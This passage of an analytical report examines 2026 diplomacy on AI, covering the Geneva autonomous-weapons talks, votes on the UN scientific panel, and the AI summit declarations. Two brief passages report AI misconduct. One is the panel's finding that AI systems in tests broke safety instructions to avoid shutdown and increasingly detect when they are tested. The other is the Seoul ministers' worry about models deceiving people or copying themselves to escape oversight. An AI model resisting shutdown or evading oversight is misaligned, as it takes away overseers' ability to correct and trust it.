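On 12 and 13 November 2026 Russia set the same kind of conditions at two annual CCW meetings, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby traps. Løvold, who quotes UN transcripts of both, reports that Russia would let observers speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole slot would have to stop. Ireland, speaking for the EU's members, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States, the United Kingdom and Panama also objected. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

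Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference itself on its opening day, Monday 16 November (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that the dispute forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

Russia's complaint about the EU's behaviour was unrelated to autonomous weapons, but it took time away from the treaty's supporters at a five-day conference. It is hard to know whether Russia intended this. It had raised the same complaint for at least two years, which suggests that the grievance was real, but because Russia opposed a treaty, it had little reason to resolve the complaint quickly.

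### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans for a treaty that were circulating before the conference began. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Either plan would have led to a binding treaty if it had succeeded.

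The United States and Russia looked set to oppose any such negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Farge puts the number of governments that backed binding rules on a short timetable at around 100. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is a looser test, so the two figures do not independently confirm each other, but both point to a large majority in favour of negotiations.

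Løvold gives the fullest account of how the text then changed.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Brackets around all the operative parts, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
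| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Square brackets in a diplomatic draft mark wording that delegations have not agreed on. By Thursday evening, they enclosed all the important wording. One of the bracketed alternatives, "consider and formulate", came from the 2023 mandate, and accepting it would have given the experts the same task they had just finished.

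Delegations also argued about what a protocol should do. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" kept this approach, but few people seemed to know what the term meant. The CCW is itself a framework convention and already has five protocols.

Overnight, the majority gave way on legal form. In three steps, the proposed protocol became an instrument that might be partly binding, and the presumption that it would be a protocol disappeared. By 2:00 the text no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed within an hour and a half. Its head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions that would allow agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. Some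 delegates suspected that this was a tactic, which would have been effective because a diplomat without instructions cannot be persuaded to agree during overnight talks.

Løvold is not a neutral witness, because the account appears in the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The drafting took place behind closed doors, but other reports confirm the most important points. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". Farge reports that diplomats spent hours overnight on a handful of words and that the talks ended after 4 a.m. Løvold, an informed observer, is the only source for the intermediate drafts, including the "framework protocol" and the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions". These drafts fit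 the known beginning and end, but no other source confirms their exact order.

Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, but the American role on that last night is also less clear than this suggests. Løvold describes the majority's concessions as attempts to bring in both countries, but in the account of the final hours, only Russia refuses. Farge likewise attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition, while listing the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. In the terms of the earlier ten-state example, blocking is a best-shot good for every state that wants no treaty, so states that share an objector's aim can keep quiet and let it take the blame. It is therefore difficult to tell from the Geneva record alone how many governments would have stopped the negotiations if Russia had not.

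### What the two-year mandate permits

According to Jurist, the draft final document gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The group may write substantive provisions and recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, a choice the parties have put off until the drafting is over. Both the group and the meeting that receives its text decide by consensus, so any party can block a protocol at either stage.

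Løvold considers this a non-committal process with no clear content, while the Swiss government calls it a "significant step forward". Which view is more accurate depends partly on how important the lost wording was.

"Elaborate" is probably the smallest loss. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee negotiated a binding treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. "Instrument" is vague but can include a treaty. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and in 2003 they adopted it as a binding protocol.

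The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, because the phrase would have committed the experts to discussing bans. Without it, a state can argue that a ban lies outside the experts' task. Thöni, the president, evidently reads the mandate differently. He told AFP that the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. Delegations that want bans can cite his view, but it does not bind the others.

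The 2023 mandate covered "elements of an instrument", while the new one covers an instrument, so the experts can now draft a complete agreement. This is real progress, but it is small for a three-year effort and falls short of what UN Secretary-General António Guterres had sought. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that he had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. One diplomat from a country that favours new laws told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

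### What the two sides argued

Russia contends that international humanitarian law, the existing rules on conduct in war, already governs autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that at the conference Russia cited a 2024 working paper in which it had argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and do so within the consensus framework.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. It had given a broader reason in New York a year earlier, when it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI. Its delegation warned of "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). This objection applies to international control of AI in general, not to any particular feature of autonomous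 weapons, so better wording on weapons would be unlikely to answer it.

The pro-treaty states replied that states had written the existing laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. They also argued that the talks were moving too slowly. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of humanitarian law, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and again asked for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

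If existing law already covers these weapons, as Russia argued, a protocol that wrote that law down should add few obligations for Russia. The Thursday and Friday drafts offered something close to this, with new rules only "where necessary" or "where appropriate", but Russia still refused to negotiate. It therefore seems to have objected more to a binding process than to duplication.

Turkey's statement in September helps explain a better version of the argument. Governments disagree about what existing law requires, and some have not joined all the treaties that contain it. A text presented as only codifying the law can settle those disagreements against them. That is a legitimate reason for a state to negotiate hard over each sentence or decline to ratify the result, but a weaker reason to stop other states from starting negotiations.

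### The votes in New York

Many of the same governments have voted on these subjects in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and its first resolution on military AI in general by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted for both.

In 2025 the United States changed sides. On 6 November the First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament resolutions before the General Assembly votes on them, approved a new resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Klare reports that the United States joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting no. That December the Assembly adopted another resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States again voted no.

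The American reversal barely changed the vote totals and did not stop either text. The resolution on military AI authorised a three-day meeting of governments in 2026, with a summary by the UN's disarmament office. In the CCW, the same switch could have ended work on a treaty even if every other party had wanted one.

Support in the Assembly has limits. On the same day in November 2025, the First Committee approved its first resolution on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons by only 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. This resolution made greater demands of particular states, calling on the nuclear powers to take immediate steps to keep humans in ultimate control of their weapons. The United States voted against it too.

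On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the review conference, 163 countries voted in the First Committee for a resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons. A yes vote creates no legal duty, and some governments probably vote yes because they give up nothing by doing so, so the result doesn't show that all 163 were ready to accept a treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were at least open to one. Even by this stricter test a large majority remains, but it could not secure the word "negotiate" in Geneva.

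### Keeping the military powers inside

Defenders of consensus argue that rules on weapons are of little use unless the states that build the weapons take part, and that those states will do so only if nobody can outvote them. Turkey made a similar argument in September, saying that the discussions were most productive within the CCW and on the basis of consensus. Thöni argued after the conference that multilateral diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" in a deeply divided world.

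The CCW's history gives the argument some support. Its parties banned blinding laser weapons by consensus in 1995, and both the United States and Russia later accepted the ban. A treaty written without them might have been clearer but bound neither country. But no army depended on blinding lasers, whereas autonomous weapons are already appearing in conflicts such as the war in Ukraine, and the major arms producers expect to need them. The 1995 case therefore suggests only that consensus can produce binding rules when powerful states have little to lose.

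The major powers have taken part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons for thirteen years without accepting a binding limit. Their participation has had some value. They joined the consensus on the September report, which describes the weapons broadly, and other governments can cite that report when dealing with them. They also agreed to two more years of drafting. But taking part has not led them to show restraint, and it has left everyone else with a weaker text.

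The argument also does not justify a veto over procedure. In November 2026 Russia's objections left two meetings on mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war without agendas, although the parties had settled the rules on those weapons long before then. A majority vote on who speaks and when would not have limited Russia's weapons.

A state does not need a veto to avoid unwanted legal duties, because a protocol binds only the states that consent to it. Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate, argued for weaker terms and then refused to ratify. Blocking the negotiations also kept the others from using the CCW to write a standard by which people might judge Russian and American weapons even if neither country joined the protocol.

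That advantage also gives states a reason to defend the consensus rule. The parties could allow majority votes on procedure and keep consensus for the text of a protocol, so the military powers could not be outvoted on substance. But the parties also adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so any state that benefits from the veto can block this change.

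## Majority votes over objections to the UN's AI panel and dialogue

In February 2026 the United States argued against the UN's scientific panel on AI, demanded a recorded vote and voted no, but the General Assembly still appointed the experts. The panel published its first report less than five months later. Winning the vote did not guarantee the panel the money and evidence it needs from governments and companies, which are free to refuse.

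### Agreement in 2025

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create the panel and the Global Dialogue. Negotiations on the details began in January 2025, with Spain and Costa Rica in charge of the text. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the June draft was the first to exclude military AI explicitly.

The United States did not ask for a vote on the AI resolution, 79/325, on 26 August 2025, but that same day it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It lost that vote 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. So fear of standing alone does not explain why it did not ask for a vote on the AI resolution.

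The negotiators almost certainly had a majority, but they wrote a text that every government could tolerate. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but warned others not to mistake this for giving up on its main demands, such as help for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity. The EU welcomed the consensus and said it sent a strong signal that the UN was still relevant. Evidently, a text can be diluted even without a veto if the majority is willing to accept a weaker text to get unanimity.

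### The vote on the forty experts

Secretary-General António Guterres drew up the list of 40 experts after an open call with published criteria attracted more than 2,600 candidates. He said two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had independently reviewed the candidates, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic.

On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the list of AI panel members and lost by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that Paraguay also voted no and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 members did not vote. The list won 98% of the yes and no votes, but only about 61% of UN members voted for it.

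The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The United States also refused to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

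The first complaint is weak as a description of the panel. The UN Charter tells the Assembly to initiate studies on economic and social cooperation, and the panel only reviews research. It cannot prescribe policy or regulate. The complaint is stronger as a prediction, because international bodies often acquire new tasks, and a government that expects this one to move towards regulation has a reason to object at the start.

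The worry about authoritarian influence has some basis, since the panel includes two experts from China, one from Russia and one from Iran. But the panel has forty members, all of whom have promised not to take instructions from any government. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The United States had a better case on transparency, or at least was not alone in its concerns. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. It said that he had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on all forty experts as a single list, so Ukraine could not abstain on him alone.

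Few of the replies dealt with the question of mandate. Spain argued that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", which supports international cooperation but not necessarily the General Assembly as its venue. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance and regretted that anyone had called a vote, as did Mexico. The United Kingdom urged the experts to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, which at least addressed how the panel could earn the trust of governments that doubted it.

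At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, without a vote to the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits the UN system. The United States was evidently willing to use the Assembly's power of appointment for bodies it approved of.

### What a majority can create

The two decisions gave the panel a mandate, a timetable and 40 members, who serve until 11 February 2029. The members present an annual report at the Dialogue and brief the Assembly up to twice a year. No single state can cancel these arrangements, and a state that votes no does not remove its citizens from the panel. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on it in a personal capacity. Only China and Germany have as many citizens on the panel.

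The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources", so they started without a new budget. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists four donors in its first report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. It says it could not have done its work without their money and help in kind. The other 190 of the UN's 193 member states could therefore benefit from the panel's work without contributing.

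The Assembly could have funded the panel from the UN's regular budget, which all members are legally bound to fund, although some pay late or not at all. It chose voluntary contributions instead, which made the panel dependent on a few donors. Germany, Japan and Spain could each end their support without breaking any rule. The same choice limits who can attend the Dialogue, because poorer delegations depend on donors for travel money.

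The panel also cannot demand evidence, because the resolution does not oblige companies to hand over test results or give the experts access to unreleased models. This is a serious gap because, according to the panel's own report, companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The report also describes the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic". The experts may consult outsiders informally, so a company can choose to help regardless of its government's view of the panel. But if the most important results are secret, the panel's forty experts know no more about them than other outsiders do.

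The Assembly cannot make anyone act on the panel's findings. Governments have no legal duty to change their laws in response to its report, whether they accept every conclusion or voted against the panel.

### The panel's first report

The experts first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write their preliminary report. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The United Nations (2026) released the report on 1 July, and the first comprehensive report is to follow in 2027.

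Its main message is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. According to one study the report cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports. Yearly reporting is slow for a subject that changes this fast, though the panel can also publish shorter briefs on particular themes.

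The report finds that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes the tests less informative. On the report's release, Bengio, who also chairs the separate International AI Safety Report, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

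Policymakers therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The report also discusses benefits at length, such as earlier detection of breast cancer and AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Its calls for investment and good governance are general, far from the attempt to "regulate or stifle" AI that the American delegate had feared.

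The panel could be so direct partly because no government negotiated the text and no expert had a veto. The report represents a "broad consensus" among the experts, and no member has to endorse every point. In the Geneva weapons talks, by contrast, one delegation's objection was enough to remove a word. However, governments are less committed to the panel's findings because they did not approve them line by line.

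### The first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. In its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU called the event "a unique moment" because it was the first meeting for all UN members devoted to governing AI.

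The United States also took part, though only at working level, five months after calling the Dialogue an overreach. This was less inconsistent than it sounds, because the Dialogue was going ahead anyway. Speaking there had little downside and committed the United States to nothing, whereas staying away would have left others to describe American policy.

Guterres used the meeting to ask for more than discussion. A United Nations transcript of the second day records a session chair recalling his call for common baselines for frontier systems, meaning the most advanced models, and common methods to verify them. Governments have not taken this up. The two co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, and UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

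- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and above all the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

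This list includes neither baselines nor verification. No delegation could veto a sentence of the summary, but the co-chairs were looking for points that most governments already shared, so the lack of a veto did not create agreement where there was none. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the Dialogue's central difficulty, because including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

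The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The resolution sets no voting rule for these consultations. If the co-chairs want a text that all governments accept, a reluctant state such as the United States, which has already made clear that it wants little from the UN on AI, will regain some of the bargaining power it lacked in the February vote.

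The common understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. An objecting state could not block their renewal alone, but it could spend the coming year persuading other states that they are not worth keeping.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

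Three days after the weapons talks in Geneva ended, the Assembly's Second Committee in New York approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. All members sit on the committee, which discusses economic and development questions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) relays the vote count from a UN press release. Russian news reports gave 42 abstentions.

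On its face, the draft supports the UN's work. It affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development, and RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, describes it as supporting the panel and the Dialogue. The Russian newspaper Kommersant quotes a passage from the draft on respecting human rights throughout the life of AI systems. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft.

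Even so, many of the panel's strongest supporters opposed it.

| Government | Earlier position on the panel | Position on the Russian draft | Reason given in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | Welcomed it; Germany and Spain are donors | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to shape a separate UN digital process before substantive talks |
| United Kingdom | Asked the experts to publish their working methods | Against | The vote showed a lack of consensus |
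| Canada and Australia | Joined the EU's statement of welcome | Against | Mainly procedural |
| Mexico | Welcomed the experts' appointment | For | Wanted others to respect the mandates that the panel and the Dialogue already have |
| United States | Voted against appointing the experts | Against | It favoured particular technologies and approaches |

Japan, another of the panel's donors, also voted no, as did Norway and Switzerland, which had joined the EU's February welcome. All three governments that funded the panel's first report were therefore on the losing side of a vote on a text presented as supporting the panel. Their voluntary funding is better evidence of their view of the panel than their votes on a resolution they did not write, so those votes probably did not reflect opposition to it.

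Of their stated reasons, the EU's is the most substantial. The separate process it meant is probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, and if so, a resolution in 2026 could bias that review before it had properly begun. Mexico evidently shared some of this concern, although it voted yes. The British argument is weaker, because any state can prevent consensus by voting no and then cite the lack of consensus as a reason to oppose the text. If the Assembly accepted that reasoning, every opponent would have a veto. The February appointments had not been unanimous either.

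Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate any existing process. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from Russian state media, that Western states had used pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology and on development aid. He said the draft appealed to countries that did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future. Procedural objections can hide other motives, and some governments may not have wanted to give Russia a diplomatic success while it was at war with Ukraine. Either way, they were objecting to this text or its sponsor, which does not imply hostility to the panel.

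The United States' November vote fits a broader pattern of opposition, but its delegation's earlier statements are much stronger evidence of that pattern. Its objection to the Russian draft was narrow, and the voting record alone doesn't distinguish its no vote from Japan's. Abstentions are just as hard to interpret. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Zambia wanted more from the UN process, but the tally groups it with states that were indifferent.

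The committee's approval was also narrow. The draft won 58% of the yes and no votes, compared with 98% for the panel's experts in February, and 104 members either opposed it or abstained. The committee held recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved that day, including a draft on sand and dust storms that passed by 179 to 3, with the United States against. The close result, rather than the demand for a vote alone, is therefore a sign that governments were unusually divided over AI.

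The Assembly's plenary was due to take up the Russian draft in December 2026. The plenary has the same 193 members as the committee, so it usually confirms the committee's decisions. In February, the majority had overruled a critic of the panel. Confirming the committee's decision in December would overrule the governments that fund the panel, and a majority cannot force them to keep funding it.

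## Refused signatures and weakened texts in AI summits and the Council of Europe treaty

AI summits have no votes and no formal veto. The host circulates a draft, the invited governments negotiate over it, and each then decides whether to endorse the result. Diplomats usually settle most of the wording weeks ahead, as Worldcrunch explains, and leave a few bracketed passages for the leaders. A refusal can't stop the host from publishing, so a reluctant state has less power than it would under the consensus rule in Geneva, but it can still bargain because the host wants its endorsement.

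Suppose the host wants a text at 8 on the 0-to-10 scale from the Geneva example, and a leading AI state will endorse nothing above 3. The host can publish at 8 without that state or at 3 with it, and will accept the weaker text if it values that state's signature more than five points of strength. A small country that made the same threat would get much less, because few people would judge the summit by its absence. The powerful state may not need to make a threat, because a host that expects a refusal can write a weak draft from the start, and such dilution is very hard to trace.

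### What three governments did at four summits

The official lists of endorsers are in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), and in the copies of the Paris and New Delhi texts published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The counts below leave out the EU and other organisations that endorsed the texts.

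| Summit | States endorsing | United States | United Kingdom | China | Words on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | "severe risks" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "potential security aspects" |

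The Seoul row shows the ministers' statement. The leaders of ten countries and the EU had issued a separate declaration the day before (UK government, 2024), and China was not part of that either.

A missing name does not prove that a government refused to sign. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* points out that Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey endorsed the Bletchley text and are also missing from the Paris list, but the American and British refusals dominated the news. The lists also grow after publication. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations when the text came out, and the official list now has 92.

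### From catastrophic harm to "security aspects"

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable general-purpose models posed particular dangers through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The ministers in Seoul were more specific, describing two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous. One was helping non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and the other was escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. No other declaration in the series set a deadline for work on severe risks.

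The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Of the 27 states that had announced the plan for thresholds in Seoul, 21 endorsed the Paris text anyway, including France, the host.

France probably left severe risks out of the statement because of its own preferences, not to win over the new Trump administration. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a draft dated 30 January 2025 that matches the final text almost word for word. The draft already omitted thresholds and included the references to diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, which Transformer predicted would put the Americans off. So France had some warning and kept its wording. By 4 February officials in Brussels were arranging the EU's approval, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Transformer also reports that Anne Bouverot, who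 led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". A draft from 2024 could still change this judgement about France's motives.

India went further with the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety", as CEPA's *AI Summitry* observes. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement. In each of its seven thematic sections, governments "take note of" or "recognize" a new platform, charter or set of guidelines without committing to use it.

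Here too the wording was settled early. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final version only in small language corrections. India's government then delayed the release by a day to collect more signatories, according to Aletihad (2026), which may have added names but didn't change the substance. CEPA attributes the broad support to the text's design, which creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. That seems right, although the word "revised" implies an earlier draft, and it is not clear who asked for the revisions.

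### The reasons for refusing and the price

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. According to CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against "excessive regulation". In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the UK had agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security.

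Britain's explanation for not signing in 2025 looks weaker after New Delhi. The UK endorsed the 2026 declaration, although it is no clearer about global governance and has only a vague paragraph on security. Downing Street denied in 2025 that it was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. But Britain's choice has matched America's at all four summits. This doesn't prove that Britain was following the US, since the government may have decided that a second refusal would be too awkward.

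As far as anyone can tell, the two countries mostly lost some goodwill and reputation by refusing to sign. LBC noted that it might look like a snub to President Macron, and Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, criticised the decision in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). But Twycross points out that the UK signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, and neither country lost its place at the next one.

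The text itself probably lost more. Fifty-eight states, including China, still supported it, but the country with most of the leading AI companies did not. News coverage also focused on the refusals instead of the text's content.

A year later, the United States endorsed a summit declaration while rejecting global governance of AI, the idea behind the summit. On 20 February 2026, Kratsios (2026) told delegates in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The declaration, published the next day, listed the United States among its endorsers. Kratsios had also advised other governments to stay out of international schemes that were "purely symbolic" or that took away control over their own affairs. The New Delhi declaration takes away no such control, but "purely symbolic" describes it fairly well.

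Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the American endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. It is noteworthy more for what it reveals about the text than for any change in American policy. That same month, the United States also declined to endorse a declaration on military AI and voted against the UN's panel of experts. In June it issued its own statement on a "pro-growth approach", which 34 other countries signed, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States evidently objects to particular kinds of content, since it will endorse a multilateral text that contains nothing it dislikes.

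### Fewer names on the military declarations

The REAIM summits on military AI also produce voluntary texts, but their support has shrunk.

| Meeting | Countries attending | States endorsing | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 80 | 57 to more than 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | Yes | No |

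Sources differ on how many endorsements the Hague text received. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), spoke of more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, while GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counted 57 states. The text was easy to accept. Critics complained that it avoided hard subjects such as AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

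China endorsed the first text but not the second, the Seoul text, which asked for more. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* reports that 61 of the 96 countries attending endorsed the Seoul text. It included a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports. The pledge might explain China's refusal, but two months later Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected less to the idea than to making the promise in that forum.

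The A Coruña text had 20 principles, including robust testing and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Only 35 of the 85 countries signed on the day, though the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that this was the first REAIM text that neither of the two leading AI states, the United States and China, supported. The text also left out the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, according to RSIS, but China still did not return.

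Some countries hesitated for reasons other than the declaration's content. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several people at the meeting, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly.

### The dispute over companies in the Council of Europe treaty

A concession in a treaty becomes part of the law, so it still matters after people stop paying attention to the text, unlike a concession in a declaration. The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated their Framework Convention on AI with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. The convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI.

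The hardest question in negotiating the Council of Europe treaty was whether it should cover private companies. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted it to cover them by default. The United States, supported by the United Kingdom, Canada and others, wanted the duties to fall on public authorities, with each state free to decide whether to extend them to companies. As an observer at the Council of Europe, the United States had no vote on adopting the text. It still had leverage, much as it would at a summit, because the Europeans wanted it to join, since so many of the companies are American.

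Under the compromise in Article 3, every party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration later.

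A party still can't ignore what companies do, but "other appropriate measures" is loose enough that a government could try to rely largely on guidance and voluntary commitments. The EU, by contrast, can meet the stricter option through its AI Act, which already regulates companies. Developers in California and Paris may therefore face quite different requirements under the same treaty.

The security exemptions go further because they are available to every party. No party has to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, and the treaty does not cover national defence. It requires parties only to assess whether they need a ban or moratorium on particular uses of AI.

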